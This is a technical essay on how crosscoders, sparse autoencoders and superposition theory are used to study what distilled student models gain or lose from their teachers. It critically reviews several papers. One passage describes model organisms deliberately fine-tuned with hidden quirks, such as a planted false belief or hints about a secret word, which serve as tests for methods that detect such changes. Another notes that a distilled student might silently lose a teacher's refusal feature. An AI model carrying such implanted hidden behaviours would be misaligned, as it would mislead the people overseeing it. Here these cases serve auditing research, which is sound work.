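Suppose a teacher and a student read the same text, and let h_T and h_S be their activations for one token, each at a chosen layer. The crosscoder converts both into a single list of feature activations, called a sparse code because most of its entries are zero:

f = ReLU(W_T h_T + W_S h_S + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activations from the shared code:

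ĥ_T = D_T f + c_T

ĥ_S = D_S f + c_S

Training reduces the squared reconstruction errors of both models together. The two models can have different widths because each has its own matrices.

A feature therefore has one activation per token but two decoder vectors, which give the direction it adds to each model's activations. If only the teacher represents the feature, the student's decoder vector should be close to zero. The usual sign of ownership is the relative decoder norm, given here as the student's share of the total length:

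r = ‖d_S‖ / (‖d_T‖ + ‖d_S‖)

Norms of 0.2 in the teacher and 1.8 in the student give r = 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to the student. A feature with r = 0.5 contributes equally to both.

The result depends on the text or images that the models process. On ordinary road signs, for instance, redness and octagonal shape always occur together, so a crosscoder needs only one feature to reconstruct the activations of both stop-sign models. The teacher's decoder vector would represent colour and shape, and the student's only colour. If researchers first scale both models' activations to the same total variance, the two vectors have the same length and r is 0.5. The feature would count as shared even though the student has no information about shape.

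### How an L1 penalty creates false differences

Early crosscoders kept the code sparse with an L1 penalty. For each feature, this adds the feature's activation times the sum of its two decoder norms to the loss. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to one model. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. (Their formula for the relative norm differs from the one above and gives 0.94 for norms of 0.2 and 1.8, so cut-offs from different papers aren't interchangeable.)

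One of the problems is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature really contributes an amount c to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount u. If no other active feature overlaps with it, that model's part of the loss is

(c − u)² + λu

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at u = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.6, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.7, and a contribution of 0.25 in the base model shrinks to nothing. The chat model's share is then 1, when it should be 0.8.

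The other problem is latent decoupling. The L1 penalty is the same for one feature with a vector in both decoders as for two features that fire on the same tokens and have one vector each. The crosscoder may therefore learn a "chat-only" copy and a "base-only" copy of a single concept. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with decoder vectors pointing in the same direction.

A BatchTopK crosscoder replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, so that k are active per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. Nothing directly penalizes decoder norms, so weak contributions no longer have to shrink. Duplicate features also become wasteful, since two copies take up two of the k places.

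Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling to check whether individual features are specific to the chat model. They find the number by which to multiply a feature's contribution to the chat model so that it best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model's activations. They divide the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

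The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most failed this test. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder assigned to the chat model passed. A causal test also favored the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues added features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, the top half reduced the divergence at the start of an answer by 50%, and the bottom half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with high relative norms reduced the divergence no more than those with lower ones.

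### New to the student, or taken from the teacher?

A feature that appears in a student during distillation may not have come from its teacher. The student might have developed it from the training text, or simply from more practice at the task. A crosscoder trained on the student before and after distillation can show what is new, but finding out whether the teacher has the same feature means including the teacher as well. With three models, each model's share of the total decoder norm distinguishes the cases:

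| Student before | Student after | Teacher | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Gained, and the teacher has it |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Gained, but not from the teacher |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | The teacher's own, not passed on |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Lost in training |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Shared throughout |

Even in the first case, the student might have developed the feature without the teacher, since independently trained networks also share features. A control student would help settle this.

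Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared students only with their own base models. The students were the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each size, Baek and Tegmark trained a crosscoder on activations from halfway through the layers of the distilled model and its base. The training text was 400 million tokens, half from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and half from general text.

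Most features were shared, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards either extreme of relative norm. The 14B pair had the highest average relative norm, which may mean that larger students develop more features of their own. The features most specific to the distilled models included one for self-reflection, where the model doubts a step and often writes "wait", and one for verification, where it checks an answer. Adding one feature's decoder vector made a distilled model think at great length about "What is 5-1?", and adding another's made it reach conclusions sooner.

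To test causality, Baek and Tegmark ablated features that fired often on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The distilled models' logits for those words fell significantly, while the base models' hardly changed. Part of this contrast arises because they ablated only features with larger decoder norms in the distilled model. They also found that some features assigned to the base model fired in reasoning contexts. They suggest that these features just represent the word "wait", partly because steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself more. But the features could also be base-only twins of shared features, produced by latent decoupling, which can occur with the L1-type penalty this crosscoder used.

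The results are good evidence that distilled models use some reasoning features differently from their base models. However, the crosscoder didn't include the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so it's unclear whether the teacher has the same features.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared two training methods on the same data. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on a stronger model's full solutions and trained another with reinforcement learning, and did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialized features, most of which stabilized early. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. With both methods, most features were still shared with the base model.

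The two versions also behaved differently outside mathematics. Fine-tuning raised the 4B model's score on a set of maths problems from 26.0% to 68.4%, but lowered its score on SciQ, a science quiz, from 78.5% to 51.8%. Reinforcement learning raised both scores, to 77.0% and 89.5%. A student that learns from a teacher's solutions may therefore gain features that work mainly on those solutions.

This experiment also leaves out the teacher, and its loss, as written, has an L1-type penalty, so some of the added features may be artefacts. Both versions went through the same procedure, so the difference between them is more convincing than the number of new features in either. But if fine-tuning moved the activations further, it might also have produced more artefacts.

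### A crosscoder that includes the teacher

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* using three-model BatchTopK crosscoders. They trained the same student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with three teachers, using on-policy distillation on maths problems. For each teacher, they trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher.

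| Teacher | Student's accuracy, before → after | Teacher's accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Features the teacher dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 41.6% → 56.6% | 60.5% | 80% | 0 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 41.6% → 49.4% | 71.1% | 26% | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.6% → 43.5% | 62.0% | 9% | 30 |

Accuracy here is the average over three sets of competition problems. A model dominates a feature if it accounts for more than half of that feature's total decoder norm.

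#### The swap readout

Decoder norms show whether a feature contributes to a model, but not how often the model uses it. The shared code doesn't show this either, because it is computed from all three models' activations together. Minder and colleagues noted that crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

Supplying one student's activation in its own slot and leaving the other student's slot empty does not solve the problem, because the two students are so similar. Let W_B and W_O be the encoder matrices for the student before and after distillation. If the two students' activations were identical, only the sum of the matrices would affect the code, so nothing in training would favor one way of dividing that sum over another. The real activations differ by only 7–12% of their size, so training determines the sum well but leaves the division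 close to its random starting point.

Suppose a feature's encoder weights are 0.9 for the earlier student and 0.1 for the later one, and the relevant activation rises from 1.0 to 1.1. Reading each student through its own slot gives 0.9 and 0.11, as if the feature had nearly disappeared. Yu and colleagues instead put the same student's activation in both slots, which gives 1.0 and 1.1. This is the swap readout. For a version s of the student, the value before the sparsity threshold is

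a_s = (W_B + W_O)h_s + W_T h_T + b

Only h_s changes between two versions, so the difference comes from the student. Yu and colleagues also rescale each version's activations to the same average size, because otherwise a general increase in size could push features over the threshold. The readout can also measure versions of the student that weren't in the crosscoder's training. However, it could miss a change in the student's use of a feature on tokens where the teacher's term is large enough to make that feature fire whatever the student does.

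#### What changed in the student

Yu and colleagues counted how often each feature fired on about 3 million tokens of new text. In all three settings, no feature appeared (went from no firings to at least ten) or disappeared (the reverse). Of the roughly 15,000 features that fired often, 98.2% changed their firing rate by less than 20% with the JustRL teacher, 99.6% with Skywork, and 99.4% with R1-7B. The trained student didn't dominate any feature either.

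The two larger teachers dominated 42 and 30 features, respectively, and continued to dominate all of them. Each version of the student had an average share of 19% of these features' decoder norms, and the student's share of any one feature changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The overall firing rates hide some movement between tokens. With JustRL, about 12% of the features active on a token before or after distillation were active at only one of those times. Some of the largest changes in firing rate involved words at which a solution changes direction:

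| Feature's strongest words | Change in student | JustRL teacher, relative to original student |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | −35% | −34% |
| "So", "Therefore" | −35% | −36% |
| "maybe", "perhaps" | +42% | +52% |

The student ended up very close to its teacher on the first two. Features for such words make up only 0.4% of the dictionary, but 12% of the 50 features that changed most with JustRL. The teacher's and original student's predictions also differed most at these words, with a KL divergence 3.0–3.6 times the average, so the training signal was strongest there. Features for these words made up 4% of the 50 most-changed features with Skywork and none with R1-7B.

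The labels are approximate, so a drop in the first "So" feature's rate doesn't simply mean that the student draws fewer conclusions. Only 18% of that feature's firings on reasoning text fell on one of the decision words, although it fired most strongly there. Another feature whose strongest words are "So" and "Therefore" became 34% more frequent in the student and is 37% more frequent in the teacher.

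Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation mainly teaches a student to use features it already shares with its teacher. Their results support this for the student distilled from JustRL, which improved substantially without gaining any features that the crosscoder could detect. The results are weaker evidence that a student can't acquire a teacher's features. JustRL is a further-trained version of the original student and dominated no features, so there were no JustRL-specific features for the student to acquire. Distillation from the teachers that did have their own features closed much less of the accuracy gap. Distillation from R1-7B hardly changed the student's output, which had an average KL divergence of 0.008 nats from the original, compared with 0.085 for JustRL.

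Many of the teacher-dominated features also have little to do with mathematics. The published examples include features for film titles, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts. A student that writes only maths solutions would rarely need these, so it may not acquire them even if it can acquire others. The two larger teachers are more than twice as wide as the student, which may limit what the student can represent. A better test would use a teacher with a clearly useful maths feature that the student lacks, and train the student until its outputs change substantially.

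#### Fine-tuning before on-policy distillation

Developers often fine-tune a student on some of the teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues tested whether this warm-up gives the student the features that on-policy distillation doesn't. They used a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student, a 4B teacher from the same family, and 704 correct solutions for the warm-up. On-policy distillation raised the student's accuracy from 9.7% to 17.6% without the warm-up and to 22.0% with it. The teacher scored 36.3%.

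The warm-up produced no new features and didn't give the student the teacher-specific ones. In a crosscoder of student and teacher, 24 features had a relative norm above 0.8 for the teacher before the warm-up and 25 did afterwards. The warm-up did change how often the student used shared features. It moved these frequencies about half as far as on-policy distillation would have along the same direction (a slope of 0.46). However, 56% of its total squared change was in other directions, or 77% if one feature for a garbled character is included. These other changes mostly concerned conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation, and they largely remained after the later distillation.

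This seems to conflict with the new features that Shi and colleagues found after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues point out that their warm-up used the later teacher's solutions to the same kind of problem, while Shi and colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model. The studies also differ in that Shi and colleagues trained every weight and used an L1-type loss, while Yu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters and used BatchTopK. Analyzing both kinds of training with the same crosscoder design would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement.

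#### Imposing the changes on another student

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the changes in feature use cause the warm-up's benefit. At each token, they used the swap readout to measure how the student's code changed from before the warm-up to after it. They decoded this change into a vector, which they added to the activations of a student distilled without a warm-up and subtracted from those of a student distilled with one, leaving the weights of both unchanged. As a control, they assigned the same changes to random features.

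| Student | Unmodified | With the change | With a shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up (change added) | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| Warm-up (change removed) | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

Adding the change brought the first student close to the second, and removing it did the reverse. Both effects are 2.7 points, measured on 100 problems with eight answers each, and their 95% intervals barely exclude zero (0.5 to 6.0 and −5.3 to −0.4).

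This is stronger evidence than a correlation between firing rates and accuracy, because it shows that changing the right features is enough to alter performance. But the vector has to be recomputed at every token by running the original student, the warmed-up student, and the teacher, so the modified student receives information that the warmed-up student has just computed. The experiment resembles activation patching between models. It shows that the crosscoder's features carry much of the warm-up's benefit at this layer, but not that the modified student could have computed the change itself.

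### Changes that a crosscoder can miss

Finding no new features means little if the crosscoder wouldn't have detected them. Yu and colleagues examined only a middle layer in each model, so they would have missed any feature that first appears near the output and any new connection between two old features. Their crosscoders also left unexplained about 18% of the variance in the student's activations and between 19% and 25% in the teachers'.

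The part of a model's activations that a crosscoder fails to reconstruct can still affect the model's outputs. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, transferring this reconstruction error from the chat model did slightly more to reproduce the chat model's outputs over full answers than transferring the crosscoder's reconstruction. At the start of an answer, the reconstruction did much better. A student could therefore change in ways that affect its longer solutions but that the crosscoder's dictionary doesn't capture.

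Small, specialized changes are particularly easy to miss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) explains that the reconstruction loss favours common features with large activations. When only k features can be active on average, the crosscoder may never learn a rare feature that fine-tuning added, even if that feature strongly affects behaviour.

They tested this on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known quirk or fault. One believed a false fact about baking, for example, and another gave hints about a secret word. The test was whether each method found a feature that matched the quirk and could control it:

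| Method | Model organisms identified |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with some features reserved as shared | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4 of 10 |

For BatchTopK with k = 200, the paper gives a total of four but lists five. Either way, an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder missed at least half of the known changes.

Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

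‖(h_after − h_before) − (D_after − D_before)f_Δ‖²

Here f_Δ contains only the features not reserved as shared, so a common feature can't account for the difference. Researchers also have each model answer the same general prompts, then run both models on both sets of answers. This gives them text on which the fine-tuning is more likely to have an effect.

Searching harder for differences risks finding some where none exist. But when Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, all the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506. Real fine-tuning produced features with relative norms well outside that range. Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data when training most of their crosscoders, but report that leaving it out didn't qualitatively change the results.

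One of their organisms had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, so it is a particularly relevant test for distillation. The method found features that fired on number sequences and words about cats. Steering the fine-tuned model against the preference made it respond that it had no favourite animal, but steering the original model toward the preference increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The features were therefore related to the trait but didn't represent it cleanly. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

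For other organisms, steering the original model along the new feature produced the fine-tuned behaviour. A feature that a crosscoder assigns to the fine-tuned model may therefore correspond to something the original could already do, even if it normally didn't.

Applying the same loss to Yu and colleagues' students would be a more sensitive test for gained features. Researchers could also train a student to have a known new feature and check that the crosscoder finds it before they interpret a failure to find new features in other students.

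### Crosscoders across architectures

Distillation often pairs models with different architectures. Crosscoders can handle models of different widths, but different tokenizers split text in different places, so researchers first have to align the tokens. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) aligned tokens between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which are not a teacher and its student.

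Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one. In artificial data with known features, crosscoders consistently learned features exclusive to one model later than shared ones. The dedicated feature crosscoder instead divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B, and shared features. A feature reserved for one model has a decoder vector of exactly zero for the other.

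On the artificial data, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually also produced more false positives. In the real models, it found a feature in Qwen that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering each one changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other model.

The design assigns features to each model before training, so the relative norm is useless as evidence that a feature is exclusive. If a researcher reserves 5% of the dictionary for each model, the crosscoder will fill those places whether or not the models differ that much. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity separately. They converted each feature's vector using a linear map between the models' activations, steered both models, and had another language model judge how similar the effects were.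 They warn that most of the features marked as exclusive don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour.

Results also depend on the random seed. Three runs with the same settings all found the broad Chinese Communist Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature. A teacher feature should therefore appear missing from the student in several runs before it is counted as lost.

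Two models may also share a concept even when only one of them has a particular representation of it. For example, Llama can discuss the Chinese government's positions without having Qwen's direction for endorsing them. Similarly, a student might use several features to respond to a property of the input that its teacher represents with one.

The opposite mistake is to treat every feature with similar decoder norms as shared. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) separately trained two five-layer language models on the same text: an ordinary transformer and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models had cosine similarities near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimated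 how much the models have in common.

That may be right, but low cosine similarity doesn't establish it. Independently trained models have different axes, so they could use a feature in the same way and still store it in unrelated directions. The comparison is more informative when a student starts from its teacher's weights, because the two models begin with the same axes. For other pairs, researchers would have to steer both models with the feature, or ablate it in both, and see whether the effects match.

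## Estimating how many of the teacher's features fit in a smaller student

If researchers know how many features the teacher has and how often they are active, they can estimate how many would fit in a student of a given width (the number of dimensions in its residual stream). Unlike a crosscoder comparison, this estimate doesn't require a trained student. However, it doesn't account for depth. DistilGPT-2 is as wide as GPT-2, so a limit based on width would not predict any lost features, yet DistilGPT-2 fails the naming task.

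### Storing features in shared dimensions

A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can store more features than this by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

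h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

A network can store two features in one dimension by making the first positive and the second negative, so h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network recovers both values. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. When each feature is active on a random 1% of inputs, both are active together, causing this error, on only 1 input in 10,000. A network that stored only the first feature would be wrong on 1 in 100. But if both features are always active, sharing the dimension makes both values wrong, and it is better to store only one feature.

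The same trade-off appeared when Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. Large models have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

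### The minimum-width argument

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a narrow student runs out of room even with superposition, so its loss can't fall below a certain floor. They take their capacity estimate from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. In their estimate, d dimensions can hold at most d × g(α) features, where

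g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)))

The sparsity α is the fraction of the time that a feature is inactive. The formula gives 4.3 features per dimension at a sparsity of 0.9, 21.7 at 0.99 and 145 at 0.999. It makes sense only for sparse features, because it never gives fewer than 2.7 features per dimension and goes to infinity as α approaches 0, although the paper lists a value of 1 at that point.

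Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- the teacher's features are sparse, with sparsity α;
- the student uses its room for the most important features first;
- the student's hidden layer is the main bottleneck for information.

A student of width d then keeps the d × g(α) most important features. Later steps can't recover information that the hidden layer has dropped, so every missing feature adds to the loss. With the teacher's F features sorted from most to least important, the lower bound on the loss is

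L* = Σ Iᵢ E[xᵢ²], summed over the features that don't fit

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and E[xᵢ²] is its mean squared activation. To keep every feature, the student needs a critical width of F/g(α). If k features are active at once on average, then 1 − α = k/F, and the critical width becomes

d* = k ln(F/k)

So the required width depends mainly on how many features are active together, and only weakly on how many there are in total.

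Sarkar and Deka applied this to Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 12. Of these, 28,665 were active on more than one token in 100,000, and an average of 218 were active on each token. These figures give a sparsity of 0.9924, about 27 features per dimension, and a critical width of 1,065. A student of width 128 would have room for 3,446 of the features and drop the other 25,219. Layers 8 and 16 gave critical widths of 1,147 and 1,186.

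### The test on five students

They then distilled Pythia-410M into five students with the teacher's depth and vocabulary but different widths. The observed loss is the per-token KL divergence from the teacher at a temperature of 2.

| Student's width | Features that fit | Features dropped | Loss from the formula | Observed loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
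| 256 | 6,892 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The formula's loss is in units of squared activation, so they fitted a line to convert it to nats:

observed loss ≈ 8.97 × formula's loss + 0.623

The line accounts for 99.3% of the variance. Sarkar and Deka interpret the slope as amplification by later layers and the constant as a baseline that comes from the architecture and doesn't depend on width.

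They also trained linear probes on layer 12 to recognize six broad properties of a text, using activations averaged over the text:

| Property | Teacher's accuracy | Accuracy at width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Is in French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Contains code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Is about sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Is a legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Is a medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

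Probes still detected all six categories in a student that should have lost 88% of the teacher's features. Sarkar and Deka argue that hundreds of features contribute to a category such as "French text", and that enough of them remain for a probe to detect it. On this view, the loss comes from thousands of finer features that each contribute very little.

That is plausible, but the probes don't test it. Their results would be much the same if the student had kept every feature, or if French words were easy to recognize from almost any network's activations. Probing an untrained network of width 128 would help rule out the second possibility. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the student reallocated capacity towards code, but the small changes are hard to interpret because each probe had only 800 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points at 84%.

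### How much of the loss is lack of room?

At a width of 1,024, the student has the same shape as its teacher, with about 405 million parameters, so the teacher's own weights would give it a loss of zero. Its actual loss is 0.586 nats. Neither width nor architecture can explain this gap, and the formula accounts for only about 0.1% of it.

Training is the more likely explanation. The student can't have started from the teacher's weights, because its loss would then have been zero from the start. It trained on about 490 million tokens, compared with about 300 billion for the teacher. When Sarkar and Deka trained the narrowest student for a third longer, its loss fell by another 2.8%. Two random seeds gave almost the same loss at that width, which shows that the result is repeatable but not that training had finished.

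If the baseline comes from unfinished training, it may well differ between widths, which would make the split between lack of room and everything else unreliable for the narrow students too. Sarkar and Deka attribute 56% of the loss at width 128 to geometry, but they count everything above 0.586 as geometric. The same method gives 10% at width 768, where the formula contributes only 2%.

The high R² is weak support because there are only five points and the loss falls steadily with width. A straight line against 1/width, which uses no information about features, has an R² of 0.98 on the same points. Sarkar and Deka also fitted a power law:

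observed loss ≈ 11.6 × width⁻⁰·⁴⁷ + 0.13

The power law has an R² of 0.998, but its constant is 0.13 instead of the first fit's 0.623. A student of width 2,048 would still have a loss of about 0.6 under the first fit, but about 0.45 under the power law. Training one student wider than the teacher would therefore be a useful test of the two fits.

#### The toy-model results

Sarkar and Deka first checked the formula on toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, where the true features are known. They report a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual losses, but their other accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. The abstract gives a median accuracy above 93%, while the results section gives a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%. An average error that large would mean the predictions were poor, unless the second figure is really an accuracy or a few very small losses produced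 very large percentage errors.

The comparison also apparently leaves out every case where the formula predicts no loss. The experiment covers 312 combinations of settings and student width, but the comparison has only 140 points, which is exactly the number of combinations for which the formula gives a loss above zero. Only four of these points have a sparsity of 0.99, the level closest to Pythia's, and the student in all four has a single dimension. The toy results therefore provide little evidence that the formula works at Pythia's sparsity.

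The paper also calls the formula a lower bound in the theorem but an upper bound in the discussion of these results, where it says that predictions were systematically too high. That remark could refer to either the full formula or a simpler version with one feature per dimension.

#### Counting the features

The teacher also exceeds the limit. A width of 1,024 should hold at most 27,568 features, but the autoencoder found 28,665. Sarkar and Deka take this as confirmation that the teacher is in superposition, but the formula already allows for superposition and, taken literally, implies that the teacher can't hold all the features found in it.

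The excess is 4%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in how many features are active at once. That number depends partly on how strongly the autoencoder's training penalizes activity. If an equally good autoencoder had half as many active features on each token, the critical width would fall from 1,065 to about 610. With twice as many, it would rise to about 1,830. For layer 8, the paper reports 7,400 active features per token in its text but 235 in its table. With the larger number, the critical width would be about 10,600.

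The proof also treats the student as a network with one hidden layer. A transformer student could compute a feature in one layer, use it in the next and then reuse its space in the residual stream. Attention can also fetch information from other tokens. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that they haven't proved the result for several layers.

### Lost features or blurred ones

Theoretical work from other groups supports the general form of the argument, but not its exact numbers. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) analysed the toy model with up to 10,000 equally important features. Dropping a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, while storing it causes interference, which adds less to the loss as the network gets wider. The two amounts become comparable at a width of roughly k ln(F/k), the same expression as Sarkar and Deka's. Trained networks narrower than this stored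 some features and dropped the others almost completely, while wider networks stored them all.

However, the expression holds only up to a constant factor that depends on how much the strength of active features varies. A factor of one half would put Pythia's critical width at about 530, and a factor of two at about 2,130. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove similar results in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* for features that are either on or off. With d dimensions and n features, a network can usually tell which features are active if at most on the order of d/log n are active at once. Guaranteeing this for every combination of active features lowers the limit to the order of √d. These results describe how capacity grows, so the theory cannot support a count as exact as 3,446.

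Guo and colleagues also found that some loss remains above the critical width, because the stored features still interfere. Sarkar and Deka's formula gives zero loss there. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) identifies interference as the main reason that narrow language models do worse. In this account, models store all their features, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/width because features overlap less in wider spaces. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/128 in a student of width 128 and 1/1,024 in the teacher, so features would interfere eight times as much in the student even if it stored all of them.

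Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. The mean squared overlap between the output vectors for different tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, and the part of the loss that depended on model size fell in proportion to width to the power −0.91. But they treated each token as a feature. Every language model needs some representation of the tokens it can produce, so these results don't show that narrow models keep rarer or more abstract features.

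A feature that the student drops can't affect its behaviour, while a blurred one still works but is more often confused with others. Sarkar and Deka didn't check which of the 28,665 features their students had. One way to check is to record the tokens on which each teacher feature fires and train a probe to predict this from the student's activations there. If the student drops the least important features first, probe accuracy should fall sharply around the 3,446th feature at width 128 and the 6,892nd at width 256. If it blurs features instead, accuracy would decline gradually. Using crosscoders, Yu and colleagues found very few features dominated by the teacher, even when it was more than twice as wide as the student. This gives some reason to doubt large-scale dropping, though crosscoders can miss rare features.

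### Which features go first?

Sarkar and Deka measure a feature's importance on Pythia by its mean squared activation. A feature that activates with a strength of 1 on 1% of tokens has an importance of 0.01. One that activates with a strength of 3 on one token in 100,000 has an importance of 0.00009, so a student too small to hold every feature should drop it much sooner. In Guo and colleagues' toy networks, when some features were more frequent than others, the rarest were also the last to get a direction as width increased, and the frequent ones took up more of the space.

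An experiment on image classifiers suggests that distilled students use fewer features than similar models trained without a teacher. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) reports that the students used an average of about 60 features per image, compared with 71 for those models and 59 for the teacher. These averages don't show whether the features the students didn't use were rare.

Studies of pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, seem to suggest the opposite. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) trained autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning and looked for matching features. When the better of two pruning methods removed 30% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, 95.7% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 56.5% of the most frequent fifth. Nearly all the paper's comparisons showed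 a similar pattern.

This doesn't directly contradict the width argument, because pruning leaves the width unchanged and these models had no further training. The matching method may also have favoured rare features. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features, but the comparisons before and after pruning often matched more than half, apparently because both autoencoders used the same seed. A rare feature receives few training updates, so its vectors in the two autoencoders could match because both stayed close to the same random starting value. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would test this.

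Borobia and colleagues also ablated single features and found that features without a close match affected the output about as much as features with one (0.498 and 0.497 nats in the unpruned Llama). But each ablation also replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which missed about 36% of the variance. This error, present in both groups, could account for almost all of the effect.

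*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) applied autoencoders trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B to pruned versions of the same models, which avoids the need to match features. The autoencoders still reconstructed the activations well, so pruned models seem to keep most of the original structure, but good average reconstruction is weak evidence that rare features survive. None of the studies establishes which features a narrow distilled student loses.

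Neither importance nor average loss measures how much a rare feature matters when it is active. Suppose a teacher has a feature that detects requests to make a particular poison and causes the teacher to refuse. If the feature fires on one token in 100,000 and losing it changes the student's output by 5 nats each time, the average loss rises by 0.00005 nats, which is far too small to notice in a student that already misses by 1.320. A probe for medical or legal text wouldn't reveal that the feature is missing either, because many other features also indicate those topics.

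An assessor concerned about a rare behaviour therefore has to test it separately. They can use the teacher's autoencoder to find texts on which the relevant feature fires, then measure the student's KL divergence from the teacher on those texts and on similar texts where the feature is inactive. A much larger divergence on the first set would suggest that the student has lost the feature or uses it differently.

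## Training a student to match its teacher's internals

Developers can train a student to resemble its teacher internally by adding a loss term that compares the two models' activations. This often improves the student's test scores, but it is much less clear whether the student also learns the teacher's mechanisms. The extra term makes that question harder to answer with similarity scores.

### The feature-matching loss

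Let h_S be the student's activation vector at some layer and h_T the teacher's at the layer paired with it. The usual loss is

L = KL(p‖q) + λ Σ ‖A h_S − h_T‖²

where the sum runs over the chosen pairs of layers and λ sets the weight of the new term. The matrix A is the projector, which converts the student's width to the teacher's. Qwen3-1.7B has a width of 2,048 and Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560, so a projector between them has about 5.2 million weights. It trains alongside the student, and developers discard it afterwards. Many versions first scale both vectors to length 1. The squared distance is then 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so only their directions count.

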